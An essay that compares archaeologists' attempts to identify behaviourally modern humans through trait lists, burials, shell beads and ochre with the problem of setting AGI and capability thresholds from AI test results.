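# What archaeology's search for modern human behaviour implies for AGI thresholds

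## What were archaeologists looking for, and what are AI evaluators looking for?

Behavioural modernity is archaeologists' term for the behaviour and culture that they once thought set living humans apart from earlier humans and from other human species such as the Neanderthals. The usual examples are making art, wearing beads and burying the dead. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though exact definitions differ. Archaeologists and AI evaluators share a practical difficulty, because neither can directly observe what they are looking for. Archaeologists have to infer a modern mind from things in the ground, and evaluators have to infer general intelligence from what a system does in tests.

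The two searches are worth comparing because archaeologists started decades earlier, and much of what they expected to find did not turn up where or when they expected it. Few researchers seem to have compared the two directly, so this comparison draws on two separate literatures. Any parallel not credited to a named author is an inference.

### Modern bodies and modern behaviour

Anatomical modernity means having the skeleton of *Homo sapiens*, regardless of behaviour. Even this has no clear starting date. The oldest candidates come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco* (2017) dates them to 315,000 years ago, give or take 34,000, and describes faces, jaws and teeth like those of modern humans, combined with a more primitive braincase. Sterelny and Hiscock (2025), in *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?*, note that the full set of modern features, including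 a globular skull, a small light face and a chin, is missing from the record for perhaps another 200,000 years. Some specialists doubt that the Moroccan fossils belong to our species. According to Scientific American, the paleoanthropologist John Hawks thinks these people may have kept the face of a much older population, one resembling the *Homo antecessor* fossils from Spain.

American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (2011) traces the idea of a separate behavioural modernity to the way European archaeologists organised their finds. By the 1920s they had divided the Palaeolithic, or Old Stone Age, into Lower, Middle and Upper phases. In Europe the blades, carved bone, ornaments and art of the Upper Palaeolithic turned up only with *Homo sapiens* fossils, and the simpler tools below them turned up with other kinds of human, so modern bodies and modern behaviour seemed to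 have arrived together. Then archaeologists trained in Europe began digging in the Near East, Africa and Asia, and found *Homo sapiens* bones with Lower or Middle Palaeolithic tools. Researchers at first assumed that the bones dated from just before the Upper Palaeolithic. They turned out to be far older, at 80,000 to 120,000 years in the caves of Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel and up to 195,000 years in Ethiopia. People with modern skeletons had therefore lived for a long time without, as far as anyone could tell, routinely making art, holding rituals, fishing, setting traps or building boats.

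Neanderthals lived during most of this period. The Max Planck Society's *The Neandertals* dates them from about 400,000 to 40,000 years ago. The table gives the main dates, all approximate.

| Years ago | What | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000–40,000 | Neanderthals | Europe, Middle East, Central Asia, western Siberia |
| 300,000 | Earliest fossils that researchers claim as *Homo sapiens* | Morocco |
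| 300,000–30,000 | Middle Stone Age: flakes struck from carefully prepared cores, stone points on handles | Africa |
| 70,000 | Incised ochre and shell beads at Blombos Cave | South Africa |
| 60,000 | Main dispersal of *Homo sapiens* | Out of Africa |
| 50,000–10,000 | Upper Palaeolithic: blades, bone tools, cave art | Eurasia |
| 11,000 | First settled villages, soon with farming | Western Asia |
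| 6,000 | First cities, with writing soon after | Mesopotamia |

The terms Middle Stone Age and Upper Palaeolithic refer to different continents as well as different periods, so anyone who contrasts them is comparing both places and periods.

### The sapient paradox

The archaeologist Colin Renfrew called the gap the "sapient paradox". *Becoming Human* (Renfrew, 2006), a lecture for a general audience, explains the reasoning most clearly. Genetic evidence indicates that the peoples of Asia, Australia, Europe and the Americas descend from humans who left Africa 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. All of their descendants have full language, which is hard to explain unless the travellers already had the capacity for it. So a child born today should differ very little in innate capacity from one born 60,000 years ago, and genetic change cannot have produced farming, cities and writing. The paradox is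 why these things took so long if people had the necessary minds all along. The summary of Renfrew's talk in CARTA's *Archaeological Evidence for Mind* (2013) describes an even longer delay, between a genetic basis 200,000 years old and a burst of construction only 10,000 years old.

Most students of behavioural modernity were troubled by the gap between the first modern skeletons and the appearance of beads and cave art. Renfrew extends the gap to villages and towns, and he treats the African beads as meagre early signs. He also changed the starting point of what he calls the "tectonic" phase, the period in which culture rather than genes drives change. In the lecture it begins with the departure from Africa, but in the 2013 summary it begins with agriculture, about 50,000 years later. The size of the paradox therefore depends heavily on which event one chooses as the end of the gap.

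The psychologist Merlin Donald raised a similar objection in *The sapient paradox* (2009). He suggested that there might be no paradox, since the last Ice Age ruled out farming until about 12,000 years ago and people took it up quickly once the climate allowed. He also suggested that there might have been no real delay. People had been building boats, painting, carving and navigating throughout the supposed wait, and the approach to modernity looks more gradual when those achievements are counted. Donald still accepted that cultural change sped up dramatically about 10,000 years ago, and he knew of no major change in the brain that would account for it. Climate seems a good explanation for the delay in farming. It also means that a capacity can go unused for tens of thousands of years because the conditions for using it are missing, and that anyone who dates the capacity by its use will get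 the date badly wrong.

### General intelligence and capability thresholds

AGI has a shorter history. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg proposed the term in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing that a writer named Gubrud had already used it. Definitions have multiplied since. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls AGI a milestone, but it builds on a Google DeepMind framework that treats intelligence as continuous and multidimensional. These views are compatible as long as someone chooses where to put the milestone, since the continuum itself doesn't determine that.

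A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. It usually concerns one kind of severe harm, such as serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, so a system could cross it while falling well short of AGI. Evaluators check for it with dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a system could give that help or cause the harm itself.

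Archaeologists want to date modern human behaviour because a date narrows down the possible causes. If the behaviour began abruptly around 50,000 years ago, long after the species did, a late genetic mutation affecting the brain is a plausible cause. If it goes back to the origin of *Homo sapiens*, it may be part of whatever made the species. And if Neanderthals had it too, an event confined to our own lineage can't fully explain it. In AI, a capability threshold is meant to trigger action, such as more security, more testing, or perhaps a decision not to release a model. An archaeologist can correct a wrong date after the next excavation, but a developer who wrongly places a model below a threshold may learn of the mistake from the harm the model causes.

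### From a marker to a capacity, and from capacities to a category

The evidence in both fields consists of markers. A marker is an observable thing, such as a bead or a test score, that people take as a sign of a capacity they cannot observe. How much it tells them depends on two quantities: how often the marker appears when the capacity is there, and how often it appears when the capacity is not. In symbols, with M for the marker and C for the capacity,

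odds of C after finding M = odds of C before × P(M given C) / P(M given not C).

If the marker is missing, the same formula applies with the chances of *not* finding it.

Finding beads can be much stronger evidence than finding none, as some invented figures show. Suppose that one in ten human groups with a capacity for symbolic thought left beads that survived and were dug up, and that groups without the capacity never did. A single bead would then prove that a group had the capacity. Finding no beads would multiply the odds by only 0.9, lowering an even chance to about 47 per cent, so an archaeologist would learn almost nothing from an empty trench.

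An AI test can have the opposite weakness, where a pass is weaker evidence than a fail. Suppose a model with some ability passes a test nine times in ten, and a model without it passes three times in ten because its training included similar questions. A pass triples the odds that a model has the ability, raising an even chance to 75 per cent. A fail divides the odds by seven, lowering an even chance to about 12 per cent. A fail would be weaker evidence than this if clumsy prompting or missing tools made able models fail more often.

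A false positive is a marker that leads people to credit a capacity that is absent. An archaeologist makes this mistake by reading a lump of ground ochre as body paint when its owner used it in glue, and an AI evaluator makes it by crediting a model with reasoning when the model had memorised the answers. A false negative occurs when people miss a capacity that is present. In an archaeological example from American Scientist, people alive today sometimes strike a few flakes off a river pebble when they need a quick cutting edge. The results are often indistinguishable from the tools of *Homo habilis*, a human species of about two million years ago. An archaeologist who had only those stones would not count their makers as modern. The equivalent in AI would be a model that fails a chemistry task because the evaluators withheld software that any real user would have supplied.

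Researchers who know the evidence best sometimes disagree about whether they are crediting a subject with too much ability or too little. Kanzi, a bonobo, learned to communicate with symbols that humans had made. Ed Hutchins, whose argument Donald reviewed, proposed that Kanzi's apparent grasp of symbols might be an illusion, because his keepers had built routines around him that did not require a fully symbolic response. Donald thought Kanzi's abilities looked richer than that, but asked how anyone could decide between the two explanations from the ape's behaviour alone. A similar doubt arises when an AI system performs well with the help of carefully written instructions, search tools and software that checks its work. But AI evaluators have a large advantage, because they can change these aids and run the test again.

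All this concerns single capacities. Calling a group "behaviourally modern" or a system "generally intelligent" also requires a rule about which capacities count, how many a candidate must have and how reliably it must show them. Two archaeologists could agree on everything a group made and ate but still disagree about whether it was modern, and better evidence would not settle a disagreement about the rule. The same archaeologist in American Scientist complains that modernity is hard to test for because it is an all-or-nothing category, and some groups that plainly have it have left no clear evidence. The same problem arises for AGI whenever a system is excellent at mathematics but poor at remembering what happened last week.

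### Three things that might jump

A discontinuity is a change much larger or faster than the earlier trend would predict. The term is of little use unless we specify whether the change was in capacity (what an agent could do under suitable conditions), performance (what observers see it do) or consequences (the effects on the world). Arguments about "the human revolution" and about sudden leaps in AI often switch from one of these to another.

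Changes in human behaviour do not seem to have tracked changes in innate capacity. Renfrew and Donald both see little sign of a major innate change after the species had formed. Sterelny and Hiscock go further and reject the idea that each advance in the archaeological record reflects an advance in individual brains. Foragers known to ethnographers live in very different ways without differing in genetic potential, and Sterelny and Hiscock think the link between ways of life and innate ability had been weakening for a very long time. They attribute much of the change to cumulative culture, which is knowledge built up over generations beyond what one person could work out alone. They argue that social, demographic and environmental causes are enough to explain the record, so it does not prove that brains changed, although they do not claim that brains stayed the same.

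Performance jumped only in some places. In *Archaeology and the Origins of Modern Humans*, Mellars contrasts a rapid change in Europe, centred on 43,000 to 35,000 years ago, with a more gradual and patchy one in Africa, where many of the same features had appeared by 70,000 to 80,000 years ago. Performance could also fall. At Varsche River in southern Africa, people made ostrich-egg flasks and heat-treated their stone from about 90,000 to 80,000 years ago, and then this local tradition disappeared. It would be odd to conclude that their descendants had become less intelligent. The largest jump in consequences followed the first villages, some 50,000 years after the date by which Renfrew thinks the human genetic make-up was largely settled.

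Capacity, performance and consequences can also change by different amounts in AI. A developer can quickly raise an existing model's scores by giving it better tools, without changing the model itself. A modest gain in capacity can also produce a large gain in performance. If errors are independent, a system that gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time will complete a hundred steps without error about 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it will do so about 90 per cent of the time. Consequences can jump even when capacity and performance stay the same, for instance when the price falls and many more people start using the system.

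The line between capacity and performance is not perfectly sharp for humans or machines. Sterelny and Hiscock point out that literacy changes how people can think as well as what they know, so some human capacities are products of the surrounding culture. A similar question is whether a model's tools are part of its capacity or only help it perform, and the answer affects how evaluators should run their tests. The question is hard to avoid with capability thresholds, because the people who write them are worried about consequences and define them in terms of capacity, but evaluators can measure only performance.

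## How was the checklist of modern behaviour made, and why did it fail?

Archaeologists usually used a trait list, a checklist of markers such as blades, bone tools and beads, to decide whether a population was behaviourally modern. The best-known early lists came from Europe, where researchers recorded what was new in the Upper Palaeolithic layers of *Homo sapiens* compared with older Neanderthal layers.

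This was a sensible way to answer a question about Europe. Mellars (1996), in *The Emergence of Biologically Modern Populations in Europe*, pointed out that archaeologists there can compare two distinct human populations that lived in the same range of environments, so differences in landscape explain less of the contrast. But researchers soon turned the list of differences between these two European populations into a test of whether people anywhere were modern. According to American Scientist, prehistorians had described an Upper Palaeolithic revolution in Europe since the 1970s, and the idea spread worldwide after a Cambridge conference in the late 1980s called "The Human Revolution". Paul Mellars and Chris Stringer edited the volume that followed in 1989.

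### What was on the European list

Mellars published one version of the list in 1996, with eight entries, and another in 2002, with twelve.

| Change in the European record | 1996 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Long, regular blades in place of flakes | One entry | One entry |
| New types of stone tool, made to more deliberate shapes | One entry | Two entries |
| Shaped tools of bone, antler and ivory | One entry | One entry |
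| Faster technological change | One entry | Not listed |
| Beads and pendants, some of material from far away | One entry | Two entries |
| Musical instruments | One entry | One entry |
| Incised bones and representational art | One entry | Two entries |
| Better-organised supply of stone | Part of a final, looser entry | One entry |
| Specialised hunting, structured living sites | Part of the same looser entry | Left out as too debated |
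| More sites, suggesting more people | Discussed separately | One entry |
| Ceremonial burial | Not listed | One tentative entry |

Three of the extra entries came from splitting old ones in two. A population's trait count therefore depends partly on how the author divides the traits. Mellars also treated population growth as a likely cause of many of the other changes in 1996, but listed it alongside them in 2002.

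The range of behaviour that had changed, from stone-working to art, impressed him most. He thought the sudden abundance of symbolic objects pointed to more complex language, and perhaps to changes in the brain.

### What McBrearty and Brooks found in Africa

The most influential attack on this picture was *The revolution that wasn't*, by Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks (2000). They also used a list, but organised it around four abilities: abstract thinking, planning depth, innovativeness (in behaviour, technology and economic life) and symbolic behaviour, which means using arbitrary signs to stand for things, people and ideas. They then matched these abilities with things an excavator could find.

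Supporters of the human revolution had dated it to between 40,000 and 50,000 years ago. McBrearty and Brooks showed that many of its supposed components had appeared in the African Middle Stone Age tens of thousands of years earlier. Their evidence included blades, very small stone tools, bone tools, specialised hunting, the use of aquatic foods, long-distance trade, pigment processing and decoration. The finds came from sites far apart in place and time, which is hard to reconcile with these behaviours arriving all at once. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that people had gradually developed them in Africa and later carried them elsewhere. In their view, archaeologists had made the earliest modern Africans look primitive by judging them from a European perspective and overlooking the depth of the African record.

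Their boldest claim was that our species began together with Middle Stone Age technology, 250,000 to 300,000 years ago. This holds only if the people who made the earliest Middle Stone Age tools count as *Homo sapiens*, and some specialists assigned their fossils to a separate species, *Homo helmei*. The less ambitious part of the argument has held up better. In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) report broad agreement that the behavioural origins of *Homo sapiens* go back to the Middle Stone Age, but continuing disagreement about the pattern and its causes.

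Mellars accepted much of the African evidence in 2002, but he also changed which traits he thought important. Blades had come first on both of his lists, but he now gave them less weight, partly because Neanderthals had occasionally made them too. He gave more weight to hide-scraping tools, shaped bone, small stone inserts for composite weapons and, above all, symbolic objects. This was a reasonable response to new evidence, but the revised weights were no longer an independent test, because he had chosen them after seeing which populations had which traits.

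Other researchers defended a late date by demanding better evidence for early finds. For anything older than 50,000 years, a passage in a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare requires fairly large numbers of clearly patterned objects from deep, sealed layers. The layers must be sealed because a bead can slip down from a younger layer into an older one. The requirement for large numbers is harder to defend as a test of capacity, because a small, mobile group that made a few beads in each generation might never meet it, even if its members had modern minds. The passage also says that only remains from the last 40,000 years "routinely" point to the ingenuity and social complexity of historic hunter-gatherers. That may well be true, but it concerns how often people did these things, and McBrearty and Brooks were mostly asking whether anyone had done them earlier.

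In 2003 the archaeologist Francesco d'Errico objected that McBrearty and Brooks had still taken their traits from particular places, mainly the African Middle Stone Age and to a lesser extent the European Upper Palaeolithic, without comparing a wide range of human societies. Later critics suggested that this mixture could have produced the appearance of gradual progress. If a list had five traits typical of early African sites and five typical of later European ones, the early sites would score about five out of ten, and scores would rise as the later traits appeared, whether or not anyone's capacities had changed.

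### Four flaws in trait lists

In 2003 Christopher Henshilwood and Curtis Marean argued that the method itself was flawed and that choosing better traits would not fix it. Another archaeologist, Lyn Wadley, had already mocked the lists as "shopping lists". Henshilwood and Marean identified four flaws: researchers derived the traits from one region's record, the traits were ambiguous, little theory justified them, and evidence of some traits was much more likely to survive in the ground than evidence of others.

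A list derived from one region reliably recognises modern people only in that region. People had crossed the sea to Australia by at least 42,000 years ago, but according to American Scientist, nothing like the European revolution preceded their arrival and they used older styles of stone tool. They would have done badly on a European checklist. More than 30,000 years ago, Australians began grinding and polishing the edges of their stone tools, which made the tools more efficient at cutting and easier to resharpen. If archaeologists had drawn up the first list in Australia, it would probably have included ground edges, and many Upper Palaeolithic Europeans would have failed. Anyone who defines AGI by the abilities of a well-educated adult is also taking markers from one population. That seems fine for finding out whether a machine can do what such adults do, but a low score would not show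 that the machine had no general ability.

A trait is ambiguous if something other than a new capacity could have produced it. A group that starts collecting shellfish and small animals may have become better at planning, or it may have grown too large to live on the local big game. Mellars argued in a 1996 paper, though not as criticism, that many of the changes in Europe could have followed from denser populations, which would have encouraged larger groups, more specialised roles and firmer territorial boundaries. He thought language had almost certainly mattered too, but the list alone could not show how much each contributed. Even stone tools are hard to interpret. *The Prehistory of the Mind* warns that two apparently different types may differ only because the makers used different rock, or because archaeologists recovered them at different stages of working.

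Some traits, such as seasonal movement, were on the lists without any good argument that they required a modern mind. Living people vary widely in how much they move with the seasons, and some other animals do it too. Blade-making looked like an intellectual advance because many archaeologists believed it yielded more cutting edge from a given weight of stone. According to American Scientist, experiments by Metin Eren and colleagues showed this to be wrong. The more likely advantage is that regular blades are easier to fit to handles. This is useful for some jobs and not for others, which would help explain why blade-making came and went in eastern Africa.

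Preservation bias is the distortion that arises because some materials survive and others decay. Bone and antler often rot in equatorial soils, so a list that includes bone tools favours people who lived somewhere cool or dry. Bone tools, notched bones, bone flutes and burials make up a third of Mellars's twelve entries, and all of them depend largely on bone surviving. Suppose that two groups each did all twelve things on a list, and that archaeologists call a group modern if they find at least six. A group will pass about 61 per cent of the time if each trait has an even chance of surviving and being found, independently of the others, but only about 5 per cent of the time if that chance is one in four. These figures are invented, but they show how two groups with identical behaviour could be classified differently.

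Regional lists and poor preservation mostly produce false negatives, while ambiguous or poorly justified traits can produce false positives. A more lenient pass mark would reduce false negatives but increase false positives, so adjusting it could not have fixed the method.

### Symbolism as the single test

Henshilwood and Marean proposed looking for symbolism instead of working through a list. Researchers widely agreed that symbolism was central to being human, and incised ochre and shell beads from South Africa seemed to be early evidence of it. In 2022, the philosophers Meneganzin and Currie called this kind of marker a "golden spike", meaning a single marker that researchers expect to settle the question. Geologists use the same term for the reference point that fixes the boundary between two periods.

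The change dealt with one of the four flaws reasonably well, because the argument for linking symbols to a distinctive kind of mind is much stronger than the argument for linking blades to one. But the other flaws remained. Nobody can tell what a perforated shell meant, or whether it meant anything, without knowing about the wearer's culture, and archaeologists usually lack that information. Specialists also disagree about which objects count as symbolic. And shell and ochre survive far better than feathers or painted skin, so a group's choice of materials could decide whether it passed.

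Meneganzin and Currie mainly object that the new test repeated the circular reasoning of the old one. Researchers began by assuming that symbolism was unique to *Homo sapiens* and took their examples of symbolic objects from *Homo sapiens* sites. They then used those examples to decide which populations were modern, so *Homo sapiens* predictably passed.

Taking markers from *Homo sapiens* sites does not make the checklist completely circular, because the same markers can still turn up elsewhere. Archaeologists have reported pigments, ornaments and burials from Neanderthal sites. The test becomes circular when researchers keep assuming that only *Homo sapiens* used symbols, and so dismiss each Neanderthal find as ambiguous or raise the standard after seeing it.

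João Zilhão remarked in 2006 that criteria meant to separate modern humans from Neanderthals ended up making some modern humans behaviourally Neanderthal and some Neanderthals behaviourally modern. Moving the boundary does not fix this overlap. A standard low enough to include every group of *Homo sapiens* will also include some Neanderthals, and raising it enough to exclude all Neanderthals will also exclude some of our own species.

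### The Rubicon expectation

Meneganzin and Currie trace both the lists and the golden spike to a habit they call the Rubicon expectation, after the river Julius Caesar crossed to take power in Rome. Researchers assume that a clear boundary exists, choose a sign of it that should work everywhere, and search the record to see who crossed it and when. The habit combines the beliefs that one great breakthrough made us human and that it left an unmistakable trace. Researchers used to explain the breakthrough too, often by a genetic change that switched on the modern mind. Meneganzin and Currie argue that many archaeologists have given up that explanation but still sort sites into modern and archaic as if it were true.

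The habit also influences which discoveries attract attention. Researchers looking for the point when behaviour became modern move that date back when they find an unusually old bead, and the find may be published in a prestigious journal. The same bead is less surprising to researchers who expect traits to appear, vanish and return, and they value it mainly as evidence of the conditions under which people made beads.

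Meneganzin and Currie call the wider change "investigative disintegration", in which scientists' picture of what they are studying changes so much that they need a different kind of explanation. Archaeologists began with what looked like a single package of behaviours, and asked what had produced it so suddenly and so long after the modern skeleton. A mutation was a suitable kind of answer to that question, even if it was wrong. Once archaeologists saw that the behaviours did not form a single package, they needed to explain why a practice lasted in one place and disappeared in another. A mutation alone explains this poorly, because people can stop making beads without any genetic change.

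Meneganzin and Currie accept that part of the story is simply that a hypothesis failed and researchers replaced it. The replacement was incomplete, and their term is most useful for explaining why. Methods designed for the old question can stay in use after the question has changed. They do not think archaeology went through a wholesale revolution of the kind Thomas Kuhn described, since researchers kept most of their data and could still understand one another.

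### What a list is still good for

Critics of the checklist still need records of the traits on it. Meneganzin and Currie argue that the remains from 100,000 to 50,000 years ago differ greatly from those of 300,000 to 200,000 years ago, and that archaeologists cannot explain the difference without documenting it. Ames and colleagues similarly argued in 2013 that archaeologists should keep tracking changes in what people made, but use the results to work out how people lived instead of whether they counted as modern.

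Mellars would claim more for the European list. Many of the most striking changes in Europe coincided closely with the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, and he thought it very improbable that Neanderthals had independently invented the whole package at the same moment. The list is best suited to this kind of argument, which compares two populations in one region. The African evidence shows only that the European changes were not the first of their kind, so it does not refute his argument.

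Kim Sterelny has suggested instead counting a group as behaviourally modern if its behaviour falls within the range that ethnographers have recorded among foragers. This standard would avoid relying on one region's ancient record. It would help less with the problem of preservation, because archaeologists have only what people left behind and can't watch them sing or tell stories, as ethnographers can.

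In American Scientist, the archaeologist John Shea shows how a checklist can be used without a pass mark. Shea took five basic ways of working stone from a scheme that Grahame Clark published in 1969, and recorded which ones appeared at sites in eastern Africa dating from 284,000 to 6,000 years ago. The methods ranged from knocking flakes off pebbles to making tiny geometric pieces for composite tools. Shea found wide variation throughout the period, rather than a steady accumulation of new methods or a revolution. He admits that the scheme is crude and that behaviour involves more than stone tools. Meneganzin and Currie add that anyone who measures variation still has to decide what to count. For example, a scheme based on how people struck stone has no category for grinding it, as people did in Australia.

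## What became of burial, ornament and symbolism as markers?

Burial, ornaments and art remained accepted as markers for longer than blades or bone tools did. But before a find can count as evidence of a modern mind, researchers have to establish how old it is, which species was responsible and that it was deliberate. They usually also have to argue that it meant something. Specialists still disagree about at least one of these points for many of the best-known finds.

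### Burial

Archaeologists have argued about Neanderthal burial since 1908, when three brothers found an old man's skeleton in a hollow in the floor of a small cave at La Chapelle-aux-Saints in France. Electron spin resonance dating suggests an age of about 50,000 years. The brothers dug quickly and recorded little about the sediment, so nobody could be sure whether Neanderthals had dug the hollow. William Rendu and colleagues excavated the site again and concluded in 2014 that Neanderthals had at least altered the hollow. The man's bones were also much less weathered than the animal bones nearby, which suggested that someone had covered him soon after death. Harold Dibble and colleagues replied in 2015 that this evidence did not establish a deliberate burial. *Pluridisciplinary evidence for burial for the La Ferrassie 8 Neandertal child* argues that Neanderthals buried a child at another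 French site, but treats whether such burials were symbolic as a separate question.

Shanidar Cave in Iraqi Kurdistan offers stronger evidence. In 1960 Ralph Solecki's team removed a block of sediment containing parts of several Neanderthals, and Solecki later argued from pollen that mourners had laid one of them on flowers. Pomeroy, Hunt and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence for funerary behaviour and lethal trauma in a new Neanderthal individual* that the flower theory has not stood up to further study. But since 2015 their excavations have uncovered the remains of more adults right beside the earlier finds. They now count at least five Neanderthals, all from about 70,000 to 75,000 years ago, in a space 1.5 metres long, a metre wide and a metre deep behind a large fallen boulder.

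Pomeroy and colleagues reject the explanation that a group huddled behind the boulder for warmth and died there together, because layers of sediment separate some of the bodies, later arrivals disturbed earlier ones, and the pollen and sediments point to a mild climate. They found signs that someone had dug a shallow hollow for one individual, Shanidar Z, but no such signs for Shanidar A, who lay about 15 centimetres lower. Shanidar A's body had come to rest in a dry natural water channel, where shallow water soon partly covered it with sediment. So the evidence for digging varies even within one small cluster, and the case for deliberate burial depends mostly on how often bodies ended up in the same place.

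Pomeroy and colleagues also argue that the choice of such a restricted spot points to a specific meaning, beyond practicality or sentiment. This seems less secure than their argument that the bodies were placed there deliberately. A sheltered channel behind a boulder would have been a convenient place for a body, and a group that remembered using it once might well have used it again.

The best-known early graves of *Homo sapiens* are at Skhul and Qafzeh, where dates from burnt flint and animal teeth range from about 80,000 to 135,000 years ago. An adolescent at Qafzeh lay with deer antlers on the chest, and a man at Skhul with the jaw of a wild boar. Many archaeologists see these objects as offerings, but others doubt that all the skeletons were in graves. In 1999 Robert Gargett applied the same standard to *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals, arguing that natural processes could account for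 the Qafzeh skeletons and several Neanderthal ones.

According to the La Ferrassie paper, fairly complete skeletons with their bones still in place are extremely rare before about 130,000 years ago, but after that they turn up for both *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals. This pattern would be unexpected if burial were a new invention of our species. Most specialists now accept that some Neanderthals buried or otherwise deliberately placed their dead, though they still dispute individual cases.

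A more contentious claim concerns *Homo naledi*, a species with a brain less than half the size of ours. Its bones lie about 30 metres underground in the Rising Star cave system in South Africa. Direct dates on two teeth give a maximum age of 335,000 years, and a mineral crust that formed around one bone gives a minimum of about 241,000. In *Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi*, Berger, Makhubela and colleagues (2025) describe parts of skeletons whose bones are still joined as in life and held in position by sediment. They argue that sediment must have covered these bodies before the flesh decayed, and that it did not simply slump over them. They think burial by other members of the species best fits the evidence.

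The team first released the claim in 2023, shortly before a Netflix documentary about it. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* judged the evidence incomplete. Later that year, another group argued in a peer-reviewed commentary that the team had shown no convincing evidence for burial or for the rock engravings it had also attributed to *Homo naledi* (Live Science, *No scientific evidence that ancient human relative buried dead and carved art*).

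*eLife* then published the final version by Berger and colleagues with two reviews, which disagreed. One reviewer had originally asked for a step-by-step account of how the bodies decayed, which joints came apart, and when sediment filled the gaps left by the flesh. This helps distinguish a body in a filled grave from one that rotted in an open hollow. The team supplied the account, and this reviewer now finds the case convincing. The other reviewer still thinks too much is unclear, particularly how *Homo naledi* got into the chambers. Today the shortest way in is more than 100 metres of difficult passages, which makes an accidental visit seem unlikely. But a 2021 study, co-written by members of the same team, suggested that the species could once have entered through a shaft in the roof of a nearby chamber and climbed over a sill about five metres high. An easier route like this would make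 it more plausible that some individuals walked in and died there.

The dispute continues. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*, published in June 2026, treats deliberate disposal of the dead as supported by the evidence. This is a weaker claim than burial, since bodies can be carried into a cave without anyone digging a grave.

The convinced reviewer praised Berger and colleagues for not inferring symbolic behaviour from the graves. The team's companion paper, *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene*, is bolder, as its title suggests. If the burials are real, either this small-brained species had something close to a modern mind, or burying the dead does not require one. We cannot tell which from the bones. Anyone who accepts the second explanation has to say what graves show about the minds of Neanderthals or the people at Qafzeh.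 Even if the claim about *Homo naledi* is wrong, burial is a poor way to tell *Homo sapiens* from Neanderthals.

### Shell beads

Shell beads became famous in 2004, when excavators at Blombos Cave in South Africa announced dozens of small pierced shells from about 75,000 years ago. They had dated the layer partly by luminescence, which estimates when sand grains were last exposed to sunlight. Much older beads are now known from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco. *Paleolithic eyed needles and the evolution of dress* puts the oldest beads from Bizmoune and other sites in north-west Africa at about 142,000 years. At Bizmoune this is a minimum age, from uranium-series dating. *Homo sapiens* probably made the beads, since Morocco also has the earliest candidate fossils for the species.

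The Levantine beads are younger than those from Bizmoune and older than those from Blombos, but there are very few. *An Early Instance of Upper Palaeolithic Personal Ornamentation from China* lists two shells from Skhul, at 100,000 to 135,000 years, and ten from Qafzeh, at 80,000 to 100,000. The Moroccan site of Taforalt has 32, from about 82,000 years ago. Some critics want early finds to be numerous, a standard that Taforalt might meet but Skhul would not.

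A hole in a shell doesn't prove that people made it into a bead, because waves and predatory snails also pierce shells. *The Origins of Fashion* describes the earliest ornaments as shells that already had holes when people collected them. By this account, people began piercing shells deliberately only by 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, at sites such as Blombos and Sibudu in South Africa. For older finds, archaeologists have to look for other signs that people used the shells as beads: wear from a string, traces of pigment, repeated choice of the same species, and a location too far from the sea for waves to have carried them there. *On holes and strings* reports that people at Qafzeh suspended shells that had natural holes.

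Neanderthals collected pierced shells too. At Cueva de los Aviones, a cave on the Spanish coast, archaeologists found one with red pigment on it in Neanderthal layers. *Middle Stone Age Ochre Processing and Behavioural Complexity* lists the other finds, including an unpierced shell with ochre on its inner side and a horse's foot bone with orange residue at one end. The excavators interpreted the unpierced shell as an ochre container, but critics replied that a shell of that kind holds too little to be useful for processing or storing ochre.

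Researchers originally dated the Aviones shells to about 50,000 years ago, close to the limit of radiocarbon dating. In 2018, uranium-thorium dating of a mineral layer that had formed over the deposit pushed them back to about 115,000 years ago. Under the original date, Neanderthals could have picked up the habit from modern humans approaching Europe, but this now looks very unlikely for Spain, because modern humans did not arrive there until some 70,000 years after the new date.

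The holes in the shells are natural at both Aviones and Qafzeh, so an archaeologist who accepts one set and rejects the other needs a reason besides the species of the owner. One reason is that the African evidence comes from many sites, and *Aterian shell beads from the coastal site of El Mnasra Cave* stresses how similar the shells are across the continent, which looks like a shared convention. The few coloured shells from Spain could reflect a convention too, or only one person's taste.

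The evidence for other proposed Neanderthal ornaments is mixed. *From Neandertals to modern humans* lists eight sites where cut marks on eagle toe bones show that someone removed the claws, and interprets the claws as pendants. The marks cannot show what happened to the claws afterwards. *Provenance, modification and use of manganese-rich rocks at Le Moustier (Dordogne, France)* notes that natural processes produced some objects that earlier researchers took for Neanderthal ornaments or engravings. Beads also occur in the Châtelperronian, a tool tradition in France from the time of the last Neanderthals there, which many archaeologists attribute to them. Modern humans were close by then, so these beads cannot show that Neanderthals invented ornaments on their own.

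### Ochre and engraved lines

Ochre is iron-rich rock that gives a red or yellow powder. Archaeologists have often treated it as a sign of symbolism because the powder makes good paint, but it can also thicken glue and help to treat hides. *The earliest unambiguous Neanderthal engravings on cave walls* acknowledges that Neanderthal pigments might have had a practical function. As early as 200,000 to 250,000 years ago, when only Neanderthals or their ancestors lived in what is now the Netherlands, somebody carried haematite, a red iron mineral, to Maastricht-Belvédère. We can therefore infer little about the owner's species or mind from a piece of ochre alone.

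Researchers have therefore looked more closely at what people did with the ochre. In *Evidence for symbolic use of ochre by Micoquian Neanderthals in Crimea*, d'Errico, Mauran and colleagues (2025) used X-ray methods and electron microscopy to examine 16 pieces from Neanderthal sites in Crimea and mainland Ukraine. They identified deliberate grinding and scoring and argue that some of the use was symbolic. Such marks make accidental collection unlikely, but they are less useful for telling whether the ochre was meant for paint or glue, because making powder for either requires grinding.

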